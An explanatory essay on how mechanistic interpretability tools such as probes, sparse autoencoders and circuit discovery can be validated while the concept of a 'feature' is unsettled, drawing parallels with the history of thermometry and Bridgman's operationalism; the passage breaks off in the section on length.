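# Validating interpretability measurements when the concepts being measured are unsettled

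## What interpretability tools measure, and why their terms are unsettled

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. They do this by examining the numbers the network computes along the way. Engineers design the procedure by which a network learns, but they do not write the rules it ends up following, so researchers have to recover those rules afterwards. They have built a range of instruments to do this, and have reported, for example, that a language model has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge or a circuit that picks the right name to finish a sentence.

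*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review with contributors from Apollo Research, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many universities, acknowledges that there is still no satisfying formal definition of "feature", although the field's most popular family of tools is designed to find features. The review adds that a confused concept can still be useful in practice. That is probably right, but it leaves open how anyone could show that a tool measures features correctly while researchers still disagree about what a feature is.

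### Inside a network

A neural network converts its input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the previous one. A neuron is one position in such a list. The numbers the network computes for a given input are its activations. Researchers treat the activations at one layer as a vector, or a point in a space with one axis per neuron. In large models this space has thousands of axes, but distance and direction are defined as they are in two dimensions.

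A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of axes. Moving along it changes the activations of many neurons in fixed proportions, just as walking north-east changes two map coordinates together. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". This suggests that one direction corresponds to gender and another to royalty, though neither has to correspond to a single neuron.

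Whether a single neuron means anything depends partly on where it is in the model. In a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, each layer adds its output to a shared running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. If someone rotated the axes of that stream and adjusted the surrounding weights to compensate, every coordinate would hold a different number but the model would behave exactly as before, so it makes little sense to ask what one coordinate stands for. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) therefore reserves the word "neuron" for places where the design treats each axis separately, for example by setting negative numbers to zero one axis at a time.

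Even there, many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues attribute this to superposition, in which a network stores more properties than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap a little. They trained very small networks to represent five artificial properties in two dimensions. When the properties were usually present, the network represented only the two most important, in perpendicular directions. When each property was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in opposite pairs. At 90% it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, but the network can tolerate this as long as few properties occur at once. For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that neurons with several meanings can also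 arise when a network has enough neurons to give each property its own.

Researchers can also change a computation while it runs. They set some activations to zero, swap in activations from a different input, or shift the whole activation vector in a chosen direction, and then observe how the output changes. These interventions are the field's main way of testing whether an internal state has any effect.

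### Three instruments

A probe starts from a property the researcher has already chosen. To look for truth, for example, the researcher collects true and false statements, runs them through the network, records the activations at some layer, and fits a simple classifier that predicts "true" or "false" from the activations alone. The probe is scored by its accuracy on statements that were not used to fit it. A linear classifier also gives the direction along which it separates the two groups.

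A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels. The researcher runs a large body of text through the network, records the activations at one location, and trains a second, much smaller network to reproduce each activation vector. This second network has a wide middle layer in which only a few units may be active at a time. Each unit in this layer is called a latent and has its own direction, and the full set of latents is the SAE's dictionary. For any new input, the SAE returns a short list of active latents with a strength for each. Their directions, scaled by these strengths, add up to approximately the original activations. The researcher then reads the passages on which a latent is most active and gives it a name such as "Arabic text", though how to score such names is a separate problem.

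SAE reconstructions only approximate a model's activations, and the error can be large. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents replaced GPT-4's own activations. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. They also cite a case where SAEs trained on general text had no good latents for refusing harmful requests, whereas SAEs trained on chat transcripts did. The training text is therefore part of the measuring instrument, as are the mathematics, the size of the dictionary, and the random numbers from which training starts.

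In circuit discovery, a researcher writes a set of prompts that exercise some ability, picks a score for how well the network does on them, and treats the network as a graph whose parts pass information to one another. The researcher then intervenes on the parts, or estimates the effects of intervening, which takes less compute, to find which parts the score depends on. The result is a smaller graph, called the circuit, which researchers usually consider a success if it reproduces the full network's performance on those prompts.

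Sharkey and colleagues sort such methods by whether the researcher starts with a role or with components. A researcher using a probe chooses a role and looks for the component that fits it, whereas one using an SAE first splits the network into components and then asks what role each one plays. The order matters for validation because a probe can only test for properties that researchers have thought of, while an SAE may return latents that nobody has a name for and that therefore have no obvious standard of comparison.

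### Five meanings of "feature"

In the literature, "feature" has at least five meanings. It can mean a neuron, such as a curve detector in the image classifier InceptionV1, or a direction in activation space. It can also mean an SAE latent, the definition that *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) adopts and that *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) calls the dominant current usage. *Position* notes that the word is also used for the nodes of a circuit. For its own argument, it defines a feature geometrically, as any subspace, and leaves whether the subspace means anything to further evidence.

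In the sense closest to ordinary speech, a feature is a property of the input that a person would recognise, such as redness or a dog's snout. Elhage and colleagues rejected this definition because a network that predicts how proteins fold might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet described, and they wanted that to count as a feature. They also rejected the most permissive definition, that any function of the input is a feature, because "cat" and "car" seem to be features while "cat plus car" seems to be a mixture of two. Their working definition of a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admitted that this is slightly circular and warned against committing to any definition too early. The definition is also hard to use as a standard for checking a particular reading, because it refers to a hypothetical network.

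The most demanding sense of "feature" comes from an analogy with software. If a trained network is like a compiled program, its features are the variables of the original source code, the primitives of whatever algorithm it runs. These need not match anything in the input. Lewis Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, gives the example of a counter inside a loop, which has a definite job that nobody could work out from the texts on which it is active. Researchers can rarely establish what the primitives are. Even for a small network trained to add numbers on a clock face, they gave successive accounts of how one layer multiplies two quantities. The first analysis checked every possible input, which made the input-output behaviour clear but established only that a product explained the layer's output well. A later conjecture was that the layer approximates (x+y)²/4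 and (x−y)²/4 and subtracts the second from the first, which gives xy. Further work found that it approximates a trigonometric integral instead.

Barez and colleagues, in the most recent of these attempts, try to require less of a feature. They define it as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation both predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects how the network handles it. Researchers can test this definition, but it does not identify a unique structure. As Barez and colleagues acknowledge, a direction that switches refusal on and off may be one of several structures in the network that qualify as features for refusal. Their wording is also inconsistent on the point that troubled Elhage and colleagues. Their definition of a concept does not require a human description, but they then introduce features as representations of human-interpretable concepts.

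### Vehicle and content

Some of this disagreement is only verbal. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) trace much of it to confusing the vehicle of a representation with its content, which philosophers of mind distinguish. The vehicle is the internal state that does the representing, such as a neuron's activity or a direction. The content is what that state stands for, such as a curve, the Golden Gate Bridge or positive sentiment. In a written word, the ink is the vehicle and the meaning is the content.

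Some of the five senses of "feature" refer to candidate vehicles (neurons, directions and latents), while recognisable properties of the input are contents. Elhage and colleagues describe features of the input as represented by directions, so the feature is the content and the direction is its vehicle. Barez and colleagues call a feature a geometric structure, by which they mean the vehicle. "The model has a million features" could therefore be a claim about the model's internal parts or about the range of things it can represent, and evidence for one claim would not be evidence for the other. Williams and colleagues distinguish two research questions. One is which contents a network represents, which might be facts about the world or merely statistics about which words go together. The other is what form the vehicles take and when they line up with single neurons.

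Something must determine that a direction (the vehicle) represents cats (its content) rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. Philosophers' proposals include the inputs that trigger the state, the behaviour it leads to, and its relations to other internal states. An SAE label written from the most activating passages relies on the inputs, whereas a steering experiment relies on the behaviour. Two researchers could therefore agree entirely about the vehicle and still assign it different contents.

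Researchers use "representation" in several senses. Machine-learning papers often use it loosely, for any pattern of activations in the middle of a network. Williams and colleagues reserve it for a state whose function is to carry information that the system then uses. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* quotes a similar recent definition by Freiesleben, which sets two conditions: the part of the model must be active when the concept occurs in the input, and changing that part must change the role the concept plays in the prediction. A successful probe alone is evidence only for the first condition. Joshi and colleagues use the word for activations after a mathematical change of coordinates. Smith, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, adds that knowledge may be tacit. A chess player's knowledge of how knights move, for example, may consist of habits and shortcuts, with no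 single internal item that states the rule. If networks hold some knowledge this way, a search for a single item that encodes it will fail even though the knowledge is there.

Researchers agree more on the meaning of "circuit", at least in outline. A circuit is part of the network's computational graph, but what counts as a node varies. Barez and colleagues describe one line of work that looks for a minimal set of components, such as attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between words), sufficient for an ability across a whole dataset. Another traces how features, usually SAE latents or close variants of them, combine to produce the answer to one prompt. Both kinds of result are called circuits, and when the nodes are latents, any doubt about whether latents are features of the network also applies to the circuit.

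### Eggs and cubes

A small invented case shows how deep the ambiguity goes once the verbal confusion is out of the way. A network looks at pictures of four kinds of object, namely red eggs, blue eggs, red cubes and blue cubes, and has to name the kind. Researchers have twenty pictures to study it with. At one layer they find that the activations mostly vary along two directions. One holds a colour number, +1 for red and −1 for blue, and the other a shape number, +1 for a cube and −1 for an egg. The next layer computes a score for each answer and picks the highest:

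- red cube: colour + shape
- red egg: colour − shape
- blue cube: shape − colour
- blue egg: −colour − shape

A red cube gives scores of 2, 0, 0 and −2, and the network answers correctly.

This layer can be described in at least three ways, all of which give the right answer on every picture. The obvious description has two features, redness and cubeness, which are the variables an engineer would use to set the weights by hand. The four kinds of object also sit at the corners of a square, so the layer can instead be described as having four features, one per kind of object, with exactly one active for each picture. A third description gives each of the twenty pictures its own feature.

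Looking at the next layer does not help either. Adding the colour number to the shape number can be described as combining two properties, but the same arithmetic can also be described as comparing the activations with a stored template for "red cube", whose coordinates are (+1, +1).

| Description | Features | Active per picture | Needed if green eggs and green cubes appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties | 2 | 2 | one more colour |
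| Kinds of object | 4 | 1 | two more kinds |
| Single pictures | 20 | 1 | one for every new picture |

As the last column shows, the descriptions agree on the twenty pictures but suggest different things about other cases. Interventions also help a little to distinguish the descriptions. Adding 2 to the colour number turns a blue egg into a red egg and a blue cube into a red cube. The property description accounts for this with a single change, while the list of four kinds needs two separate changes and doesn't explain why they are identical.

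An SAE might learn latents for kinds or individual pictures rather than for properties. Its training favours accurate reconstruction with few active latents, and a picture with both properties needs two property latents but only one latent for its kind. If the layer also carries minor details that differ from kind to kind, such as a furry surface or a slight translucency, a dictionary of two properties loses them, a dictionary of four kinds keeps some, and a dictionary of twenty pictures keeps them all. As the SAE grows wider, its latents could well change from properties to kinds to individual pictures. Smith makes the same point with three colours and three shapes, which an SAE could record as six elements or memorise as nine combinations. Sharkey and colleagues note that, in the limit, an SAE assigns one latent to each data point.

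One response is to place all three descriptions on a spectrum instead of looking for the correct one. At one end the features are memorised data points, in the middle they divide the inputs into cases, and at the far end they are the primitives of the algorithm. Each description has its uses. If the network treats all red eggs alike, a safety tester can check four cases instead of every possible picture, whatever the primitives are. Some knowledge, such as the birthdays of celebrities, has no underlying rule, so a list of memorised items may be the most accurate account of it. Williams and colleagues reach a similar view from the philosophy of biology, where neither the organ nor the cell is treated as the one true unit. They suggest judging a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

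Some researchers still think a privileged set exists. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* (2026) formalises this hypothesis and predicts that larger SAEs should recover a growing collection of stable features, with the earlier ones persisting. The prediction held for SAEs trained on two large embedding models, which counts against the worry that latents are mere by-products of dictionary size. It is less clear that stability identifies the primitives, since "red egg" could be as stable as "red". Opinion also seems to have moved away from the idea of a privileged set. Looking back on the 2024 essay, Smith judged that its title should have said "is wrong", that far fewer researchers now take SAE latents for the true variables of a model, and that SAEs are useful mainly for exploration.

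### When two tools disagree

A probe and a steering experiment that both target truth can find different directions in the same layer, and both can be correct. *stefanhex's shortform* describes a simple setting where this happens. If activations are places on a map, a true statement shifts the activation one step east, a false one shifts it one step west, and an unrelated property shifts it north-east by varying amounts. The best detector of truth subtracts the distance north from the distance east, which cancels the unrelated shifts, so its direction points south-east. Changing only the truth value, however, requires a push due east. A push of one step east and one step south would add two steps of truth but also move the unrelated property one step backward.

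Joshi and colleagues think much of the field's trouble is that the same word stands for different target quantities in different papers. "Does this layer handle refusal?" could mean that its activations predict refusal, that changing them changes how often the model refuses, or that a particular change would have made the model refuse one particular prompt. A yes to one of these does not imply a yes to the next. They compare this to two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same until somebody brings a magnet. A new tool may simply reveal a difference that the old one could not detect.

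Not every disagreement between tools can be explained by saying that they measure different things, because tools also fail. Joshi and colleagues themselves note that the scores for SAE labels can be high even on random structure. If a researcher explains every conflict this way, no tool can ever be shown to be wrong. The direct way to tell whether one of two conflicting tools is wrong or they measure different things would be to compare each reading with the feature itself, but nobody has access to the feature except through some such tool. Physicists had the same difficulty with thermometers before they had a definition of temperature.

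## Temperature: how thermometers were tested before temperature was defined

Early thermometers had no common scale. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman marked instruments against his own standard. The remedy was to mark every thermometer at two events that always happen at the same temperature, and to divide the space between the marks equally. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Hasok Chang's history of thermometry, lists the candidates people proposed between about 1600 and 1771, including melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water in which someone could hold a hand still.

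Scientists eventually adopted the freezing and boiling of water as fixed points, although the boiling point varied more than it seemed to. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) describes how the Royal Society appointed a committee in 1776 because even the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit in where they marked boiling. Air pressure explained part of the variation, and dissolved air also mattered. Jean-André de Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive the air out, and the water then reached 112.2°C before boiling explosively. The steam above boiling water, at a set pressure, proved a more reliable standard. Even that worked partly by luck, because ordinary air contains enough dust for steam to condense at the usual temperature, and nobody had thought to filter the air.

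None of this checking required numbers. A thermoscope, a tube of liquid without a scale, shows whether one thing is hotter than another, so it also shows whether boiling water raises the liquid to the same height today as yesterday. Assigning numbers between the two marks was harder.

### The coordination problem

Suppose thermometer makers fill one tube with mercury, one with alcohol and one with water. They mark each tube at 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, then divide the length between the marks into a hundred equal parts. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. This scale is accurate only if the liquid expands by the same amount for every degree, which cannot be true of all three.

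Chang reduced the difficulty to four steps, which Papale (2024), in *From the philosophy of measurement to the philosophy of classification*, quotes and builds on. In outline:

1. Scientists want to measure a quantity X, such as temperature.
2. They cannot observe X directly, so they infer it from something they can observe, Y, such as the height of a column of mercury.
3. The inference needs a law that gives X for each value of Y, written X = f(Y).
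4. To discover or test the form of f, they would need values of both X and Y, and X is what they do not yet know how to measure.

Philosophers call this the coordination problem. In a 2023 interview, The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, Chang described running into it. The natural way to check a mercury thermometer is to plot the mercury's volume against the real temperature and see whether the line is straight, which requires a thermometer one already trusts. A good theory of how liquids expand would also work, but physicists could only test such a theory with thermometers.

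One response, held by the physicist Ernst Mach, is that there is no fact about which fluid expands most evenly, because "equal steps of temperature" has no meaning until somebody picks a standard fluid. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, classes this as conventionalism. On a strict reading of the physicist Percy Bridgman, each measuring procedure defines its own quantity. Realists, who think temperature exists independently of measurement, need a way to tell which thermometer, if any, is right.

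### De Luc's mixtures

In work published in 1772, De Luc tried to create a known temperature without using a thermometer. Equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, mixed in an insulated vessel, should end up exactly halfway between the two temperatures. Other proportions should give other points on the scale. De Luc calculated the temperature of each mixture and compared it with the readings of thermometers placed in the water.

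His scale ran from 0 to 80, so the halfway point was 40. In that mixture the mercury thermometer read 38.6, olive oil 37.8, camomile oil 37.2, thyme oil 37.0, alcohol ("spirit") 33.7 and water 19.2. Mercury was closest to 40, and de Luc concluded that nature had provided it for making thermometers.

The calculation assumes that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature or, in modern terms, that the specific heat of water is constant. The result depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose, for illustration, that water above 40 degrees needed 10% less heat per degree than water below 40. The hot half would give up only 36 units of heat in cooling from 80 to 40, while the cold half would need 40 units to warm up to 40. The mixture would settle at 38 instead, and olive oil would be more accurate than mercury. If the hot water needed 10% more heat per degree,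 the mixture would settle at about 41.8, and mercury would be off by more than three degrees.

Nobody could check the assumption independently, because measuring the specific heat of water at different temperatures requires a thermometer. The theories of the day did not settle it either. Most of them treated heat as a fluid called caloric. John Dalton, writing in 1808, belonged to a school that took a body's caloric to be its temperature multiplied by its capacity for heat. He noted that hot and cold water shrink slightly when they mix, and inferred that their capacity for heat shrinks too. The same caloric in a smaller capacity means a higher temperature, just as the same water stands higher in a narrower bucket, so he concluded that the mixtures had to be hotter than de Luc had calculated. Dalton wrote that there was little point in mixing water until someone settled whether its specific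 heat was constant. René-Just Haüy, who followed Lavoisier's rival version of the caloric theory, had argued the opposite in 1803, that the mixtures were colder than de Luc had calculated.

In 1821, Pierre-Simon Laplace used caloric theory to argue for a different instrument, the air thermometer. He assumed that the pressure of a gas is proportional to ρ²c², where ρ is its density and c is the free caloric in each molecule, and that temperature is proportional to ρc². Together, these assumptions make pressure proportional to density times temperature. At constant pressure, the volume of the gas rises in exact proportion to temperature, so an air thermometer would be perfectly correct. As the NYU notes show, this conclusion has the same form as the modern ideal gas law. Physicists later abandoned caloric and both of Laplace's premises. A derivation from theory can evidently lead to a good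 instrument from bad premises, and nobody in 1821 could tell that Laplace's premises were bad.

### Regnault's comparability test

In work published in 1847, the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another under the same conditions, a property he called comparability. He left open whether any instrument gave the true temperature. If a type of thermometer does give the true temperature, all thermometers of that type must give the same reading under the same conditions, so a type that fails the test cannot be accurate, however temperature is eventually defined.

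Regnault tested mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass. The mercury's visible rise depends on how much more it expands than its container, and some kinds of glass expand more than others. The table shows how many degrees Celsius each thermometer read above or below an air thermometer.

| Air thermometer | Choisy-le-Roi crystal | Ordinary glass | Green glass | Swedish glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
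| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 | +0.40 | −0.20 | +0.30 | +0.15 |
| 200 | +1.25 | −0.30 | +0.80 | +0.50 |
| 250 | +3.00 | +0.05 | +1.85 | +1.44 |
| 300 | +5.72 | +1.08 | – | – |
| 350 | +10.50 | +4.00 | – | – |

At 350 degrees the two mercury thermometers read 360.50 and 354.00, a difference of 6.5 degrees. At 150 degrees the whole spread was only 0.6 degrees, so a laboratory that measured only near the boiling point of water would have seen little disagreement.

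Regnault tested air thermometers, which measure temperature by the pressure of enclosed air, by varying the density of the air. One instrument held air at a pressure of 763 millimetres of mercury at zero degrees and the other at 583, so the second held about a quarter less air in the same space. The largest difference in the series was 0.29 degrees, near the top of the range, where one read 339.68 and the other 339.39. Regnault concluded that the air thermometer was the only instrument to trust above 100 degrees.

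This test was stronger than de Luc's because it assumed less. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the hypothesis under test or in any assumption used to derive the prediction. Someone who disliked de Luc's result could blame the assumption about the specific heat of water, as Dalton did. Regnault's comparison used almost no theory of heat, so a defender of mercury had little else to blame. His apparatus relied on mercury thermometers only to measure the air temperature in some thin connecting tubes. Any error from this would have been small, because the tubes held little air and were at temperatures where mercury thermometers agreed well.

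The test needs one assumption, which Chang calls the principle of single value: a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. Without it, one could accept that an oven has one temperature-in-crystal and another temperature-in-ordinary-glass, and a disagreement between the two thermometers would not count as a failure. Chang does not think that logic or experience can prove the principle. It is part of what people mean by a real quantity, and Chang allows that such principles could turn out to be false.

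Passing the test shows that a type of thermometer is consistent, but not that its readings are correct. Thermometers with their needles glued at 20 would agree perfectly. More realistically, if air expanded faster at high temperatures than at low ones, every air thermometer would have the same distortion, and Regnault's test would not have detected it. Several types of thermometer might also each pass and still disagree with one another, or none might pass. Regnault found that a thermometer filled with a sulphurous gas read almost three degrees below an air thermometer at around 320 degrees, but that comparison alone could not show which was wrong.

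The test also doesn't specify what to vary or how closely the readings must agree. Granados Mateo notes that one can always think of another parameter, so an experimenter eventually has to judge that the agreement is good enough to build on. Regnault's judgement looks reasonable because the two types of thermometer differed so much, with readings disagreeing by roughly 0.3 degrees for one type and 6.5 for the other. For an interpretability tool such as a sparse autoencoder, a similar test would change something that should not affect the result, like the random seed, and measure how much the readings change.

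### Agreement between different instruments

Thermometers of different types are less likely to agree by accident. Claude Pouillet showed this in 1837 when he measured the freezing point of mercury, where a mercury thermometer is useless. His bismuth-copper electrical thermometer, which he had checked against an air thermometer, gave −40.5°C, and six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of that. No one had proved that any of the three types was reliable at such low temperatures, but they work by different physical effects, so a shared error would have been a considerable coincidence.

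The same reasoning counted against the method the potter Josiah Wedgwood proposed in 1782, which measured the heat of kilns by how much small pieces of clay shrank. Wedgwood's conversion to Fahrenheit put the melting point of gold at 5,237 degrees. Rival methods, based on the expansion of metals or air, gave values from 1,301 to 2,590, and the modern value is about 1,948. According to the NYU notes, Chang thinks that each rival method was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was their agreement with one another. Although they agreed only loosely, their values were all much closer to the modern one than Wedgwood's was. Methods that share a mistaken assumption would also agree, so agreement is good evidence only to the extent that the methods differ.

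### Kelvin's definition and the corrections that followed

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a definition of temperature that did not depend on any particular substance. He found one in the theory of heat engines, machines that take heat from a hot body, turn some of it into work and pass the rest to a cold one. Sadi Carnot had shown in 1824 that the efficiency of a perfect engine depends only on the temperatures of the two bodies, not on whether it runs on steam or air. In 1848 Thomson therefore defined the degree so that a unit of heat passing through a perfect engine would yield the same work for each degree between the hot body and the cold one, anywhere on the scale.

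Carnot's theory assumed that an engine uses up no heat, as a waterwheel uses up no water. James Joule convinced Thomson that this was wrong and that engines convert heat into work. In 1854 Thomson replaced the definition with a new one, in which the ratio of two temperatures is the ratio of the heat a perfect engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other:

T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂

If a perfect engine takes in 400 units of heat from a hot body and gives out 300 to a cold one, the hot body's absolute temperature is four-thirds that of the cold one.

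The two definitions put hot and cold things in the same order but space them differently. When an air thermometer reads 200°C, Thomson's calculation for the first scale gives about 180, with both set to 0 and 100 at the freezing and boiling points of water. On the second scale, the air thermometer is within 0.2 degrees of the absolute value. This agreement was partly by design, since Joule had suggested a relation that would tie the new temperature to the air thermometer, and Thomson found it convenient. The agreement is therefore not fully independent evidence that either the definition or the instrument is right.

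Nobody can build a perfect engine, so Thomson and Joule needed another way to connect the definition of absolute temperature to real measurements. They argued that a thermometer filled with an ideal gas would read absolute temperature exactly, and then measured how far real gases depart from the ideal by forcing them through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would come out at the same temperature, but real gases generally cool a little, and the amount of cooling gives a correction. For air the corrections were small. At 300 degrees on the absolute scale, shifted so that zero is the melting point of ice, the air thermometer reads about 299.6. Much larger corrections would have undermined Regnault's choice of the air thermometer.

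There is an obvious circle here, because Joule and Thomson used ordinary thermometers to measure the cooling that was supposed to correct ordinary thermometers. A later procedure, which the NYU notes credit to Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier, shows why this need not be fatal. It writes the law for a real gas as

pv = (1 − φ)RT

where p is pressure, v is volume, R is a constant, T is absolute temperature and φ is a small number that measures how far the gas departs from the ideal. To estimate φ one needs T. The procedure uses the uncorrected air thermometer reading instead, works out φ, corrects the thermometer, and can then repeat the calculation with the better reading.

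The estimate of φ for air varies as one over the cube of absolute temperature. At 300°C, the starting error of about 0.4 degrees therefore changes φ by only about 0.2% of its value, and φ itself is only about 0.0001 there at normal pressure. Because an error in the thermometer produces a much smaller error in the correction, repeating the calculation makes the readings converge. This holds for air in this range. According to the notes, one has to check for each gas that the corrections get smaller, and that different gases lead to the same readings.

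### Epistemic iteration

Chang calls this way of making progress epistemic iteration. Scientists start from a standard they know is imperfect, use it to learn something, and then use what they learn to correct it. For temperature, the first standard was bodily sensation. People trusted the thermoscope because its liquid usually rose when things felt warmer, and then began to trust it over their own skin. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, the two hands feel different temperatures, but a thermoscope gives a single reading. Caves also feel warmer in winter than in summer, though a thermoscope shows the opposite.

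A new standard must mostly agree with the old one, or there would be no reason to think that both concern the same thing. Chang calls this requirement the principle of respect. A thermoscope that rose in snow and fell in fire, for example, would not have led anyone to revise their idea of heat. But the new standard does not follow logically from the old one and may contradict it in some cases.

Iteration can also fail. In the interview with The HPS Podcast, Chang gives the example of alchemy, which produced useful discoveries but never achieved its central aim of making gold. On this account, the sign of success is that successive corrections converge on something stable enough to build on. Chang adds that we need not pretend this is the absolute truth.

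### Whether temperature was there to be found

Philosophers disagree about what such convergence shows. Chang and Bas van Fraassen take a coherentist view, in which a measurement is justified by how well it fits with the rest of a system of instruments and theory. As Tal puts their position, scientists cannot answer "what is temperature?" and "what counts as measuring it?" separately, so they refine both answers together. Chang even holds that an abstract concept like absolute temperature has no values for measurements to approach until somebody successfully connects it to physical operations. This still differs from Mach's view that the choice of fluid is a convention, because the preference for air rested on detailed experiments that could have come out differently.

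Realists accept this history but dispute the conclusion. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic loops and measurement realism*, argues that successful measurement reveals fixed points in the world, even if every theory about them later changes. One reason is that methods based on different theories produce similar results. Early in the twentieth century, Jean Perrin estimated Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance, from the random jostling of tiny grains in a liquid. Robert Millikan got a similar number from the electric charge on oil drops, where jostling only interfered with the measurement. Isaac's other reason is the precision of modern measurements. Nineteenth-century estimates of such constants typically had two or three significant figures, but by 2014 physicists knew Avogadro's number to more than nine. Convention cannot make repeated measurements agree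 that closely if the quantity being measured is not stable.

This is persuasive about fixed points but less so about the distances between them, which Isaac also counts as features of the world. Thomson's two definitions kept the fixed points and their order but changed the distances, and the second was preferred partly because it kept existing thermometers nearly right. A realist can answer that the second also gives simpler laws. Papale, on the coherentist side, denies that anyone can know how things are independently of us, but still allows that air thermometers are objectively better than mercury ones by the standards that scientists developed.

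The dispute makes little difference at first to someone validating an instrument, because realists and coherentists ask for the same evidence: stable readings, agreement between unlike methods, and successive corrections that get smaller. It starts to matter when two types of instrument both pass these tests but disagree with each other. A realist will suppose that one of them is wrong or that they measure different things, while a coherentist can choose the one that fits better with everything else.

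### Why features are a harder case

Temperature had an advantage over features because people could tell hotter from colder long before they had numbers, and almost everything they knew about heat fitted a single order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* attributes a classification of scales to the psychophysicist S. S. Stevens. In this classification, a thermoscope gives an ordinal scale, which shows only order. Celsius is an interval scale, on which differences are also meaningful, and Kelvin is a ratio scale, on which ratios are meaningful as well. The lowest type, a nominal scale, only sorts things into classes, and someone who asks which features a network has is still deciding what the classes are.

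Papale argues that the coordination problem also arises for classification, in two forms. First, scientists decide whether an object belongs to a category by comparing it with known or supposed members, but they can only test whether that kind of resemblance is a good guide if they have another way of knowing which objects are members. Second, they have to infer how the categories relate to one another, since an object can only be assigned to a category within some system of categories. Both problems apply to features. A researcher must decide whether a particular direction in activation space counts as a feature, and also whether the network's features as a whole represent colours and shapes or kinds of object.

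Papale's example is a dispute about a newly identified group of microbes, the Methanonatronarchaeia. Two teams started from the same protein data and put the group in different places on the tree of life. One team had removed the fast-evolving parts of the sequences as noise, and the other replied that this can also remove information. Papale doubts that more data would settle the dispute, since different genes have different histories. Both teams also assumed that the history is a branching tree, although some genes pass sideways between lineages. Their methods could not test this assumption because both methods built trees. Similarly, agreement among interpretability tools that all look for directions is no evidence that directions are the right kind of thing to look for.

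Isaac's defence of realism does not help here because it explicitly excludes classification. The structure of numbers is fixed before anyone uses them to describe the world, so if two thermometers read 354 and 360.5, no redefinition removes the gap. Categories are more flexible. When guinea pigs turned out to differ from typical rodents, biologists could widen or narrow the category, and the existing classification did not force either choice.

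The principle of single value weakens in the same way. If two thermometers in an oven read 354 and 360.5 degrees, at least one is wrong, because the oven cannot be at both temperatures. But more than one description of an object can be true, since a red egg is also red and an egg. If one dictionary has a latent for "red" and another has a latent for "red egg", that difference alone doesn't make either one mistaken. Researchers can't use Regnault's test to judge the dictionaries until they decide which descriptions conflict.

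Narrower questions do have single answers. For example, researchers can remove a given direction and measure how much a model's refusal rate falls on a given set of prompts. Two laboratories that follow the same procedure should get the same number. Researchers can apply Regnault's test to readings like this without agreeing on what a feature is.

Interpretability researchers also have far more control over what they study than the early thermometer makers had. *Pluralizing measurement*, a study of how scientists determined the flattening of the Earth, argues that coordination problems are less severe the better scientists can predict and experiment on their target. Networks are favourable targets by that standard, because researchers can rerun a network on the same input and change any activation. This control is more useful for answering questions about effects than for choosing the units,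 because several descriptions can fit the same intervention, as they did with the eggs and cubes.

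## Length and hunger: concepts defined by a measuring procedure

Percy Bridgman, a physicist at Harvard, had the thermometer makers' problem in a severe form. His laboratory produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had reached before, and at those pressures every existing gauge broke down. Each time he beat his own record, he needed a new way to measure the pressure. The experience made him suspicious of any concept used where no one could measure it.

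Hasok Chang's *Operationalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009) tells this story and adds a second motive. In 1914 Bridgman unexpectedly had to teach Einstein's special relativity. Einstein had noticed that physicists spoke of distant events as happening "at the same time" without saying how to check. His procedure was to send light from each event to the midpoint between them and see whether the beams arrived together. Bridgman concluded that physics had needed a revolution only because physicists had used a familiar word where its usual procedure did not work.

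Bridgman (1927) proposed in *The logic of modern physics* that a concept means "nothing more than a set of operations", the steps someone carries out to measure it. This view is called operationalism, and a definition of this kind is called an operational definition.

### Two kinds of length

Bridgman's main example was length. Someone measuring a table lays a ruler along it and counts the units, while someone measuring the distance to the moon times a beam of light there and back. The procedures have almost nothing in common except that both give an answer in metres. Bridgman wrote that, strictly, two sets of operations make two concepts and should have two names. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on measurement calls them "length-1" and "length-2".

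Percy Bridgman found it hard to specify even how to measure length with a ruler. Relativity had shown that an object's measured length depends on its speed, so he asked how a physicist should measure a moving street car. Should the physicist run and jump on from behind, or let the car pick him up from in front? Does the ruler's material now matter? Bridgman thought only experiments could show which details were irrelevant.

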